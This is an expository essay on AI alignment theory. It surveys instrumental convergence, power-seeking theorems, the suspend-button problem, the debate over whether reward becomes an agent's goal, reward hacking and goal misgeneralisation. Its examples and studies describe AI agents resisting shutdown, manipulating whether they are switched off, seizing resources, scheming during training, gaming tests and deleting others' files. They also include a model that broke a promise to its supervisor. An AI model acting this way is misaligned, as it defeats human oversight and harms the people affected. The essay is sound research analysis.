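| 0.1 | 7.04 | 0.70 | 15.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.32 | 3.16 | 19.0 |
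| 1 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Giving diversity and well-being half their proper weight preserves most of the value, even under perfect optimisation, because the last units of revenue would require sacrificing so much of both that a moderate weight is enough to prevent it, though a tenth of the proper weight preserves little. The shape of the constraint matters just as much. In the factory where $x + z \le 10$, each unit of water taken from the river always allows one more unit of output, so an agent that values water at 0.9 times as much as output still drains the river completely. Partial concern for what the reward omits therefore protects it well where each further sacrifice yields less, but may not protect it at all where the agent can keep trading at a constant rate.

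## The classical view: open-ended goals give reasons to gain resources and avoid interruption

The theorems on omitted attributes assume that the agent already controls a budget. The second half of the classical argument is about how much the agent would try to control. Breaking a vase helps with very few tasks, but money, computing power and freedom from interruption help with nearly all of them. If an agent chooses actions by how well they serve its task, an observer could therefore predict some of its side effects without knowing the task. The agent would tend to take resources that other people were using and get in the way of anyone who tried to stop it.

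Omohundro (2008) gave an early version of this argument in *The basic AI drives*, against the assumption that an AI system with a harmless goal will be harmless. He described AI systems' drives to protect themselves, acquire resources, and use those resources efficiently, and concluded that intelligent systems need careful design to keep them from doing harm.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its usual form in a 2012 paper and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

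1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very capable agent need not care about what people care about. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
2. Some things raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.
3. Capable agents are therefore likely to pursue these things as instrumental goals. Steps 2 and 3 together make up the instrumental convergence thesis.
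4. People own resources that such an agent could use, and they may try to switch it off or change its goals.
5. So a capable agent is likely to act against people, unless its goal gives their interests enough weight.

*Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow's critical study of the thesis, quotes Bostrom's example of an agent that only wants to calculate the decimals of pi. Bostrom argues that such an agent would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate potential threats, and that human beings might be both resources and threats. He concludes cautiously that "we can begin to see the outlines of an argument" for fearing existential catastrophe by default.

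Step 3 does not follow from step 2. Gallow says that being a billionaire would be useful, but trying to become one would take too much time and might well fail. An agent has reason to pursue something only if the expected benefit outweighs the downsides of pursuing it, including harm to anything else the agent values. The standard example in favour of step 3 is a case where the pursuit has almost no downsides.

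### A broom that fills a cauldron

*Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) uses an example from the film *Fantasia*, which retells the sorcerer's apprentice fable that Wiener used. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose the enchantment is a computer program that scores the outcome 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise. The broom estimates the expected score of each action it considers and takes one with a high expected score. As with the robot that earned 1 for a box at the far wall, the expected score is the probability of success, $p$.

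After a few trips the cauldron looks full, and $p$ is 0.99. Suppose the remaining 1% consists of a 0.5% chance of a slow leak, a 0.3% chance that "full" means slightly above the brim, and a 0.2% chance that somebody will tip the cauldron over. Adding more water guards against the first two and raises $p$ to 0.998. Barring the door guards against the third. Neither action lowers the score, because the score doesn't depend on the state of the floor or on who can get into the room. So the broom floods the workshop and bars the door, even though the task looked finite. Soares makes the same point starting from 99.9%, where the broom can still use any spare resources to make success slightly more certain.

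Soares blames the flood on two features of the program. It leaves out other things Mickey cares about, and it maximises the expected score. Changing either feature would prevent the flood. If flooding the floor lowered the score by 0.01, the broom would not fetch the extra water, which raises the expected score by only 0.008. A broom that stopped once $p$ reached 0.99 would not fetch it either. Mickey presumably wanted this second kind of helper, one that uses some ingenuity but does not "try too hard". Soares adds that a system with a modest overall task may still contain parts that optimise without limit, such as a subprocess that reduces memory use.

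The calculation counts anything that raises the probability of success as promoting the goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and doubts that the existing accounts, based on probability or on fit, can support the argument's alarming conclusions. This is a bigger problem for an agent whose goals nobody has written down as a score than for the broom, whose program determines what promotes its goal by computing a probability.

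### The suspend button

In the film, Mickey tries to stop the broom and fails. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Mickey will interrupt the broom before it has filled the cauldron. The chance of success is then $0.95 \times 0.99 \approx 0.94$, and preventing the interruption would raise it to 0.99. That increase is about six times the gain from the extra water. The broom has this reason to avoid interruption even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't complete the task once it has stopped. If the cauldron would stay full without further attention, stopping the broom after it had filled the cauldron wouldn't lower the chance of success.

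A designer could try to fix this by scoring the broom for a full cauldron until somebody presses a suspend button, and for being suspended after that, but the broom would then have a reason to influence whether anyone presses the button. If suspension is certain to succeed and scores 1, while filling the cauldron has an expected score of 0.99, the broom gains 0.01 by getting Mickey to press the button. If suspension scores only 0.5, the broom gains 0.49 by keeping Mickey away. Soares points out that a system might also meet the technical definition of suspension after building a helper to keep filling the cauldron.

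The designer could instead set the two expected scores exactly equal, so that the broom gains nothing by causing or preventing a press. Soares explains that the broom would then plan as if the probability of a press were zero. It wouldn't tamper with the button, but it would have no reason to keep the button working. It would accept a software update that deleted the button's code as unused, and might build helpers that ignore the button. Soares wanted a design in which people can switch the system over, the system has no incentive to influence that choice, and it has an incentive to avoid breaking the switch by accident. In 2017 Soares knew of no design with all three properties.

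### Three times in four

The broom example shows that some goals give an agent reason to resist shutdown, but arguing that this is typical requires a claim about goals in general. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) developed what they call the first formal theory of how optimal policies tend to behave across many reward functions.

For example, suppose an agent has two actions. The first shuts it down permanently. The second takes it to a junction, from which it can move to any one of three end states and stay there. Each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties have zero probability. If the agent maximises its long-run average reward, only the state it ends up in matters. Counting shutdown, there are four possible end states, each equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutting down is therefore optimal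 with probability 1/4, and going to the junction with probability 3/4.

This advantage shrinks if the agent discounts the future. With discount factor $\gamma$, and after rescaling, shutdown is worth its own reward $r_0$, while the junction is worth

$$(1-\gamma)\, r_J + \gamma \max(r_1, r_2, r_3),$$

where $r_J$ is the reward for the one step spent at the junction. If all rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that $r_0$ falls below this quantity equals the quantity's average. The average of $r_J$ is 1/2 and the average of the largest of three rewards is 3/4, so the junction is better with probability

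$$\frac{1}{2}(1-\gamma) + \frac{3}{4}\gamma = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\gamma}{4}.$$

An agent that looks only one step ahead ($\gamma = 0$) prefers the junction half the time, while an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ prefers it 72.5% of the time.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to get what it might want from there on:

$$\text{POWER}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s, \gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

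Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the best return the agent could get from state $s$ under reward function $R$. The formula subtracts the reward for being in $s$ because the agent can no longer influence it. The factor in front keeps the value finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. In the small case, with uniform rewards, shutdown has a power of 1/2 and the junction 3/4.

### What the theorems require

The general theorems don't depend on any particular distribution. Turner and colleagues start from any reward function, shuffle which state gets which reward, and count how many of the shuffled versions favour each action. Suppose the four end states, shutdown first, have rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0, so shutdown is best. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and the next state gives 2, 3, 1 and 0, and now the junction is best. Every assignment that favours shutdown has its own partner like this that favours the junction,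 so at least as many assignments favour the junction as favour shutdown. In this example, shutdown has the highest reward in only 6 of the 24 orderings, and the junction is best in the other 18. The theorems' general claim about "most" reward functions is weaker than this three-in-four majority. It guarantees only that at least as many shuffled versions favour the action with more options as favour the other one.

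For an agent that maximises average reward, the main condition is that, after relabelling the states, the long-run outcomes available after one choice include a copy of those available after the other. Neither set may overlap with the remaining long-run outcomes that could be optimal. For results that hold at every discount rate, the copy must match step by step, which Turner and colleagues admit is hard to satisfy. The small case does not meet this stricter condition, because the agent reaches shutdown in one step and the other end states in two. It would meet the condition if the agent could also wait at the junction for ever. All the theorems assume a finite number of states and actions, and a policy that is optimal for its reward.

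When the conditions hold, the results apply to many environments in which the agent can die or shut down. In the video game Pac-Man, a ghost that catches the player ends the game in one unchanging state, while a surviving player can reach thousands of long-run outcomes. Most reward functions on the game's states therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the usual score.

Optimal policies do not always seek power, though. Turner and colleagues give an example with two routes. One keeps three end states within reach and has a power of 3/4, while the other keeps only two of them and has a power of 2/3. The less powerful route is optimal for two thirds of random rewards, because the more powerful route is a detour unless the best end state is the one the other route can't reach.

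They also apply their reasoning to a robot in a room with a vase. Contrary to the usual conclusion, they find that optimal policies tend not to break the vase straight away, because breaking it removes options. This is a result about most reward functions, and nearly every way of assigning rewards to states gives a room with a broken vase a different reward from one with an intact vase. A reward for moving a box does not, since it depends only on where the box is. Rewards that ignore most of the world are very rare among all possible rewards, but they are the ones designers write. We can therefore infer little about designers' rewards from a theorem about most reward functions, and have to work out what they favour in each particular case, as with the broom.

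An older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, described in Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), more closely matches the incomplete rewards in the classical argument. In the model, the universe consists of separate regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to each. If the agent is indifferent to a region and can gain by using that region's resources elsewhere, every optimal strategy interferes with the region, usually by taking its resources. If the agent cares about the region, but only up to an amount $c$, the same holds whenever the gain elsewhere exceeds $c$. In the model's main example, the agent can use up one ordered bit in one region to create an ordered bit in another, so an agent that values bits in the human region even slightly less than bits elsewhere keeps moving them out.

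Thorstad, a philosopher, finds this plausible but not very informative, since no theorem is needed to explain why people who care nothing for coffee beans grind them up. The model also takes the weights as given. If designers gave the human region the highest weight, the same agent would move resources into it. This is a fair criticism of the model as a prediction of disaster, but it does not refute the conditional claim that if an agent gives people too little weight and can use what they own, it has reason to take it.

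### Agents with random desires

Gallow tests Bostrom's argument by starting from its premise that intelligence places no restriction on goals. If that is right, someone who knows nothing else about a superintelligent agent should treat its desires as a random draw. Gallow calls the agent Sia and assumes that Sia's desires favour no possible world on average, are symmetric around that average, and are independent from one world to another. Under these assumptions, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer any act $A$ to an act $B$ as to prefer $B$ to $A$, so it is as likely to prefer leaving a power station alone as taking it over.

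With three or more options, if the desires also follow normal distributions, there is a bias toward acts with more predictable outcomes. The expected utility of an act with many possible outcomes is an average over all of them, which tends to be middling, while an act with one certain outcome can be very good or very bad, so it is the best option more often. In Gallow's illustration of three acts, the most predictable is best about 38% of the time and the least predictable about 29%. It isn't obvious that gaining resources or improving one's own mind makes the future more predictable, and it may well make it less so.

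When Sia makes a series of decisions, Gallow does find a bias towards keeping options open. Suppose that each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different prize the next day. With ten prizes, the first is the best one time in ten, so Sia waits on the first day nine times in ten. The same reasoning gives three in four for the junction, so Gallow largely agrees with Turner and colleagues on the mathematics, but they disagree about what it means for people.

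Gallow argues that keeping options open differs from staying alive. In one example, an agent called Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. Sia faces the same choice again after surviving each round. If Sia's desires are random, Sia is much more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices. A bias towards options also doesn't clearly favour getting rid of people, since other decision-makers create many of the choices an agent faces. Even where the bias favours a harmful act, that act may be more likely than some alternative but still very unlikely overall. Gallow compares this with asking someone for a number between one and a billion. People like round numbers, so 500,000,000 is a more likely answer than 456,034, but hardly anyone will give it.

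Of the goals on Bostrom's list, keeping one's present desires has the strongest support. Suppose an agent, Sia, will later choose between two prizes and could first adopt new desires that would make it choose the first. If Sia cares only about which prize it gets, keeping its present desires is never worse than adopting the new ones, and is better whenever it now prefers the second prize. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow concludes that the biases "at best weakly support" Bostrom's view that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

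This is a strong reply to the argument that disaster is likely if we know nothing about an agent's goals. It is much weaker against the argument from an incomplete reward, because nobody chooses a reward at random. Gallow also raises this point, saying that an agent trained for a task is probably more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things it could want, but sets it aside to examine Bostrom's argument. Some tasks give an agent little reason to accumulate resources. In Gallow's example, an agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would lose time by hoarding them, though it might still push past everyone in the shop. An agent that runs a power grid or a long research project has more time to benefit from extra resources and more to lose from an interruption.

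### From useful to catastrophic

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that writers often conflate. The first is that power would help achieve many goals. The second is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it. The third is that they are likely to pursue it so far that success would be catastrophic for humanity. An argument for human extinction or permanent disempowerment depends on the third claim. Thorstad would find money useful but also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, and so would not rob a bank even with no chance of getting caught.

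Turner and colleagues do not prove the third claim. They conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense when the discount factor is close to 1, but write that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers others. They use "power" to mean the ability to achieve goals of any kind, and Thorstad notes that an agent might want it to benefit humanity or save the whales. However, harmful side effects often require only the second claim. An agent that takes over a hospital's computers to finish a calculation sooner does serious harm without disempowering humanity.

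Thorstad also objects to counting states, by imagining a designer who replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it counts sheep. If Dreamland has seven states and the junction still leads to three, the best end state is in Dreamland for seven in ten random rewards, so most random rewards favour going there. If this would work on a real agent, the danger is easy to fix. If it wouldn't, presumably because a sensible agent would see that the dream states are much alike, then the number of states on each side is a poor guide to what the agent would do.

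This seems right about the counting argument, whose result depends on how finely someone divides the world into states. But the broom would have no reason to choose Dreamland. The cauldron would stay empty however many sheep the broom could count there, so its score would be 0 in all those states. The broom has a reason to avoid shutdown because of what its score measures, regardless of how many states there are.

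A further objection is that the number of shuffled rewards favouring an action doesn't show how likely an agent is to take it. Suppose someone could help an old woman across the street, which they value at 1, or rob her, which they value at −100. Swapping the two values gives a person who would rather rob her, and adding blackmail and murder to the list greatly increases the number of shuffled versions that favour a crime. But these extra versions don't make a decent person more likely to commit one. Thorstad argues that an agent reasonably able to learn values, trained in reasonably well-chosen environments, could not easily have ended up with shuffled values either. Turner and colleagues had acknowledged that designers try to specify good rewards, but warned that rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find.

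The example works because the person values robbing the woman at −100. If an agent's reward covers only money and the agent cares about nothing else, it values the robbery at the amount of money in her purse. Other concerns also keep Thorstad from robbing the bank. So the objection defeats an argument from the number of bad goals, but whether a particular agent would do such harm still depends on how much weight it gives to what its reward omits. Tarsney (2025) analyses the thesis with formal decision theory in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* and reaches a similarly mixed verdict. The claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal contains at least an element of truth, Tarsney concludes, but may be of limited use for prediction.

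### Agents that optimise imperfectly

No trained agent follows an optimal policy in a complicated environment, and Turner and colleagues caution that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later extended the theory to agents that are not optimal, including those that settle for a good enough result. It is enough that a change in the reward would redirect the agent's behaviour towards different outcomes. As Thorstad (2024) points out, though, Turner and Tadepalli describe the extension's application to advanced trained agents as "speculation". That application depends on the idea that different rewards would give an agent different internal goals, and researchers disagree about whether trained networks have goals at all.

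In the small case, the tendency weakens gradually as the agent chooses optimally less often. Suppose an agent chooses optimally with probability $k$ and otherwise picks its first action by tossing a coin. With long-run average reward, it goes to the junction with probability $0.5 + 0.25k$, which is 75% for a perfect agent and 62.5% for one that chooses optimally half the time.

Errors in prediction matter more when the possible gain is small. Soares calls the broom's search "sorta-argmax" because it looks for a high-scoring action without having time to examine every one. Suppose the broom compares two plans, and its estimate of each plan's chance of success has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If one plan is better by 0.1 points, the broom picks it about 51% of the time. If the plan is better by 5 points, as when it prevented Mickey's interruption,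 the broom picks it about 96% of the time. A clumsy optimiser may therefore never fetch the last unnecessary bucket but still reliably prevent a likely interruption.

Trial-and-error training has a similar limit. The GRPO algorithm compares a group of attempts at the same problem. If every attempt succeeds, the model learns nothing from that group, because no attempt scores above the average. With eight attempts per group, this happens in about 92% of groups for a model that succeeds 99% of the time, but in fewer than 2% for one that succeeds 60% of the time, so nearly every group changes the second model. Outcome training therefore puts little pressure on a model to make a near-certain success slightly more certain, and much more pressure on it to find whatever turns frequent failure into success. An agent that plans explicitly could still work out the value of extra certainty, even if training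 never rewarded it for doing so.

Some of the usual examples therefore apply poorly to imperfect agents. An agent that has already finished its job is unlikely to build defences against one-in-a-thousand accidents, unless it searches very thoroughly and extra effort carries no penalty. The argument applies better to an agent stuck halfway through a task because it lacks a password, has run out of computing time, or is about to lose its connection. Getting past the obstacle could raise its chance of success from almost nothing to quite high, so even an agent that searches crudely would find it worthwhile. A slight concern for whoever put the obstacle there might not outweigh such a large gain.

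## The view that reward shapes behaviour without becoming the agent's goal

The classical arguments describe agents that pursue their reward. The robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem keeps changing the world until its proxy is as high as possible, and Soares's broom estimates its score before every action. A trained neural network may do neither. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argued that reward strengthens some of a network's habits of thought and action over others, and that there is no general reason to expect the network to end up pursuing reward itself. Turner had also helped to build the classical case, as first author of the theorems on power-seeking.

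### Where reward enters the update

Let $\theta$ stand for the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If $G(\tau)$ is the return of a trajectory $\tau$, the expected return is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, G(\tau).$$

Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, move $\theta$ in the direction that raises $J$ fastest.

1. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, so $\nabla J = \sum_\tau \nabla p_\theta(\tau)\, G(\tau)$.
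2. Since $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$, this equals the average of $G(\tau)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)$ over the trajectories that the policy itself produces. The algorithm can therefore estimate it by letting the agent act.
3. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they don't depend on $\theta$.

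The result is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, G(\tau) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right].$$

Each term $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is a direction of change to the parameters that would make the action taken more likely in that situation. The return is a single number that sets how far to move. Subtracting a baseline from the return, as GRPO does with the group's average, does not change the direction of the average update.

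Reward acts as a multiplier on changes to the network. The update works even if the network never receives reward as an input, represents it or predicts it.

### A careless action that pays slightly more

Suppose a coding agent that is short of disk space can delete some files without checking whose they are, or check first. The careless action earns 0.1 more on average, perhaps because the agent more often finishes in time. One parameter sets the probability $p$ of the careless action, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The direction of change is then $1-p$ after a careless action and $-p$ after a careful one. If the careful action earns $r$, the average update is

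$$p(1-p)(r + 0.1) - (1-p)\,p\,r = p(1-p) \times 0.1.$$

In this example, how quickly the agent becomes careless depends as much on its starting habit as on the reward. When the agent is careless 1% of the time, the push towards carelessness is about 0.001. At 50% it is 0.025, or 25 times as strong. With updates of this size, an agent that starts at 10% needs about 130 updates to reach 50%, one that starts at 1% needs about 1,080, and one that starts at 0.1% needs about 10,100.

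Those figures average over chance, but real training uses a limited number of attempts. If the careless action has a probability of one in a million and the situation comes up 100,000 times, the agent has only about a 10% chance of ever trying it. An action it never tries receives no reward, so no update reinforces it directly. The action may still become more likely indirectly, because a network uses the same parameters in many situations. In Turner's example, someone who already runs away from wolves is frightened by a bear and may learn to run from large furry animals in general.

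GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so it can reinforce a trivial gain as strongly as a big one when every attempt succeeds and the scores differ only slightly. If seven careful attempts score 0.9 and one careless attempt scores 1, the careless one gets an advantage of about 2.6. It would get the same advantage if it scored 0.901. Normally some attempts fail outright, which makes the standard deviation much larger, so a small difference in score produces only a small difference in advantage.

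### Turner's case

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, and those were mostly about recognising and grabbing trash. If the robot later learns enough about the world to understand what the button does, it still has no obvious reason to seize it, because its decisions come from computations about trash and pressing the button puts no trash away. A robot that thought ahead might even avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of tidying up. Here, the argument that agents tend to preserve their goals becomes a reason to doubt that they will pursue reward.

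Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their main aim.

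Theorems guarantee that certain algorithms will find the policy with the most reward, but they assume very thorough exploration. Turner points out that if cocaine on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, a person who learned this way would eventually travel there to take it. Real agents don't explore like that, partly because trying everything once would soon destroy them.

Turner concluded that researchers should stop looking for a reward that would be safe to maximise and instead ask which computations a given reward will strengthen. If this is right, we can't apply the theorem on omitted attributes to a trained network just because its training reward was incomplete. The theorem applies only to an agent that keeps looking for further trades, and a network that has learned a collection of trash-collecting habits may never look for any.

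The negative claim seems clearly right, since nothing in the derivation turns the reward into a goal. Turner's separate prediction that reward will not become the main goal in practice depends on which computations exist for training to strengthen. The essay covers policy-gradient methods that don't learn an explicit model of the environment, and Turner noted that starting from a pretrained language model would change the initial computations in ways still to be analysed.

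### How training could produce a goal anyway

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that, in a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform one of trying to complete the task. Suppose, in the two-action case, that trying to do the task satisfies the grader 90% of the time, while working out what the grader will accept satisfies it every time. The difference is 0.1, so the push towards thinking about the grader is again $p(1-p) \times 0.1$. This supports Christiano if the network already thinks about the grader sometimes. If it has no concept of a grader, $p$ is effectively zero and Turner's argument holds.

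Evan Hubinger and colleagues had described another route in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Training searches over networks, but the resulting network may itself search over plans for the one that best achieves some objective. They called this learned optimisation, and warned that the learned objective may differ from the one used in training. Selection on outcomes could favour such a network because a planner can work out what to do in a situation it has never met, while habits have to fit each situation separately. Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote the paper, told Turner that it already contained the essay's basic point. Turner disagreed, partly because the paper calls reward an objective. But both hold that the learned goal need not be reward, which is the important point for side effects. An agent that plans to make its tests pass by any available means has much the same reasons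 to ignore a stranger's files as one that plans to earn reward.

The writer Gwern has argued that even a simple training algorithm can produce an agent that adapts to reward by itself. Suppose a network repeatedly chooses between two levers, one of which gives a reward more often. A network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after someone swaps the reward rates. A network that has memory, receives its past rewards as input and has trained through many swaps will change levers after a few failures, even though its parameters are no longer being updated. If the good lever gives a reward 70% of the time and the bad one 30%, and a swap had a 2% chance beforehand, five failures in a row make a swap more likely than not. The network has learned to act on that kind of evidence because doing so brought more reward during training.

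This example shows that policy-gradient training can produce reward-seeking, but not that it usually does, because the example requires rewards that the agent can see and an environment that keeps changing. Language-model agents rarely see the reward used to update them, but a coding agent does see whether its tests pass, and that result is often close to the reward.

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, combine these views by treating reward as selection. A pattern of computation gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. They consider a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. Several quite different agents would do equally well:

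- an agent that seeks reward for its own sake;
- an agent with some long-term goal that behaves well in training so that it will have influence later, which they call a schemer;
- an agent with a patchwork of narrower motives, such as passing tests in one context and pleasing the rater in another.

An agent that does what its developers intended will earn less reward than any of these if some of the tests are wrong. That counts against it but doesn't rule it out, because training doesn't optimise behaviour perfectly and some motives are much more likely than others from the start. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models finish training without hacks that would have earned more reward, because the models never tried them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* extends the idea from reward-seekers to agents that pursue something close to reward, such as their own continued influence.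 Developers could tell the two apart by credibly offering high reward for harmful behaviour. A reward-seeker would accept, while an influence-seeker would refuse, knowing that developers would then train the behaviour away. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the model leaves out an important influence, the effect of an AI's own reflection on its motives.

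Training on varied tasks may favour general motives. In *Physics of RL*, a toy model from 2026, an agent can approach each task either by reasoning about reward or by using skills specific to that task. Learning on one task carries over to similar ones. If reasoning about reward has an initial advantage and carries over at least as well as the specific skills, adding more kinds of task eventually makes it dominant, even if it starts out very rare. The model assumes both conditions. It also assumes that getting better at a task through one approach doesn't improve the other, which its author calls unrealistic. The result is best treated as a hypothesis to test experimentally.

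### Reward hacking as evidence

Language models often cheat on their tasks, and many readers took this as proof that Turner had been wrong. Turner replies that "reward hacking" covers two different things. A model may exploit a flaw in the task, for example by writing the expected test results directly into its code. Or it may try to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the program that computes it. Nearly all known cases are of the first kind. When researchers at Anthropic deliberately trained a model on a series of increasingly serious kinds of gaming, it then altered its own reward function in well under 1% of trials.

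A model's cheating doesn't show that a faulty reward caused it. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes gaming a task from exploiting a badly specified training reward, and speculates that training a model to be eager to satisfy people could make it game tasks even if none of its training tasks could be gamed. A model's written reasoning is also inconclusive, because "This will get a higher reward" may express a goal or may just be a loose way of saying that something will work.

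A better test is to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the automated grader preferred one style of code, such as single quotation marks, and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the alternative. The other set reversed these preferences. The documents never described how a model behaved, so they gave the copies no behaviour to imitate.

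During the run, the models increasingly sided with the grader. Their choices between two parties other than the grader changed much less. The researchers then tested honesty instead of code style. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The late version broke it 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time after reading the reverse. The early version's rates were 40% and 24%.

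A fixed habit of finishing tasks doesn't easily explain this result, because such a habit wouldn't depend so heavily on what the grader wanted. But Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking more broadly than Turner does. They count a model as reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. None of their models had to choose between reward and a finished task in Turner's sense. The evidence also comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways.

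They also tested two other models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. For gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, the average shift in code style toward the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points in the original to 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, it rose only from 2 to 15 points. Learning to cheat in one way therefore seems to make a model more responsive to graders in general, though the size of the effect differed greatly between the two models.

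Turner has since accepted that pretrained models already know the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about it from the start. Reward optimisation now seems more likely to Turner than it did in 2022, but Turner still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously. The original expectation that reward would be at most a weak, secondary motive now looks doubtful for language models trained heavily on outcomes. Reward hacking alone still can't establish a desire for reward.

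### Which goal the agent learns

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is right. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game, and the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and often ignored the coin. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues something other than what its designers intended. A better measure of success would not have helped, because the reward already measured exactly what the designers wanted. They needed to include training levels where running to the right-hand end did not lead to the coin.

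Including a few such levels may not be enough. Suppose the coin is somewhere else in 1% of levels. An agent that always runs right succeeds 99% of the time, and ordinary training, which raises the average, may stop there. *Regret* is the gap between what an agent achieves and the best it could have achieved. In the unusual levels the agent's regret is 1, the maximum, so a method that minimises the worst regret across all kinds of level would reject this agent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises average return but not when it approximately minimises the largest expected regret. In small grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, although they didn't always find the policy that minimises the largest expected regret.

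Modern language models go through several stages of training, and the goal from one stage may affect the next. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in mazes. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, and most of the agents trained on one object and then on another. Afterwards they put each agent in mazes with two objects, many of which it had never seen, and recorded which one it reached first.

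Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the pairs they had held back. This suggests the agents weren't choosing at random. They generally paid more attention to shape than to colour, although the reward depended equally on both. Preferences from the first stage lasted through the second, even when the new object had none of the old features.

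Old preferences could also block new ones. An agent that learned to find black crosses and then red crosses tended to value crosses strongly and redness much less. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which the size of each update depends on the same $p(1-p)$ factor as in the two-action case, where $p$ is now the chance of reaching the object. If an agent already reaches red crosses 99% of the time because it likes crosses, the factor is only about 0.01, so each update changes the agent very little. For an agent that reaches them half the time, the factor is 0.25.

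With this model, Brown and Young could predict the preferences of agents trained in two stages using data only from agents trained in one stage. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order had a real but fairly small effect. The agents were small image-processing networks in mazes, with one training run each, and nobody knows which features of a software task correspond to shape. The experiment still makes it plausible that an early habit, careful or careless, can survive later training that provides no incentive to change it.

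### Careless habits without a desire for reward

The coding agent can delete files without having reward as its goal. Deleting them helped it succeed during training, the updates strengthened the habit, and the habit may persist in deployment, where nobody computes a reward. Even if Turner is completely right about agents' goals, outcome training can make agents more careless on tasks where carelessness increases reward and they sometimes try it.

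This view changes what kind of damage we should expect. An agent that searches for the highest possible reward might discover a harmful shortcut that nobody had thought of and take it for a tiny gain in reward. An agent that acts from habit will mostly repeat shortcuts that worked in training, or similar ones, and may miss many others that would increase its reward. The things its reward leaves out therefore need not fall to their lowest possible levels. This is less reassuring if the agent has learned to plan towards some goal of its own, because it can then find new shortcuts while it works.

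The same arithmetic applies to penalties. Suppose designers subtract 0.3 from the careless action's reward, so that it now earns 0.2 less than the careful one. If the agent chooses the careless action with a probability of 50%, the push against it is 0.05, but at 0.1% the push is only 0.0002. Training therefore removes common faults quickly and rare ones very slowly, which is a problem if the rare ones do the most harm.

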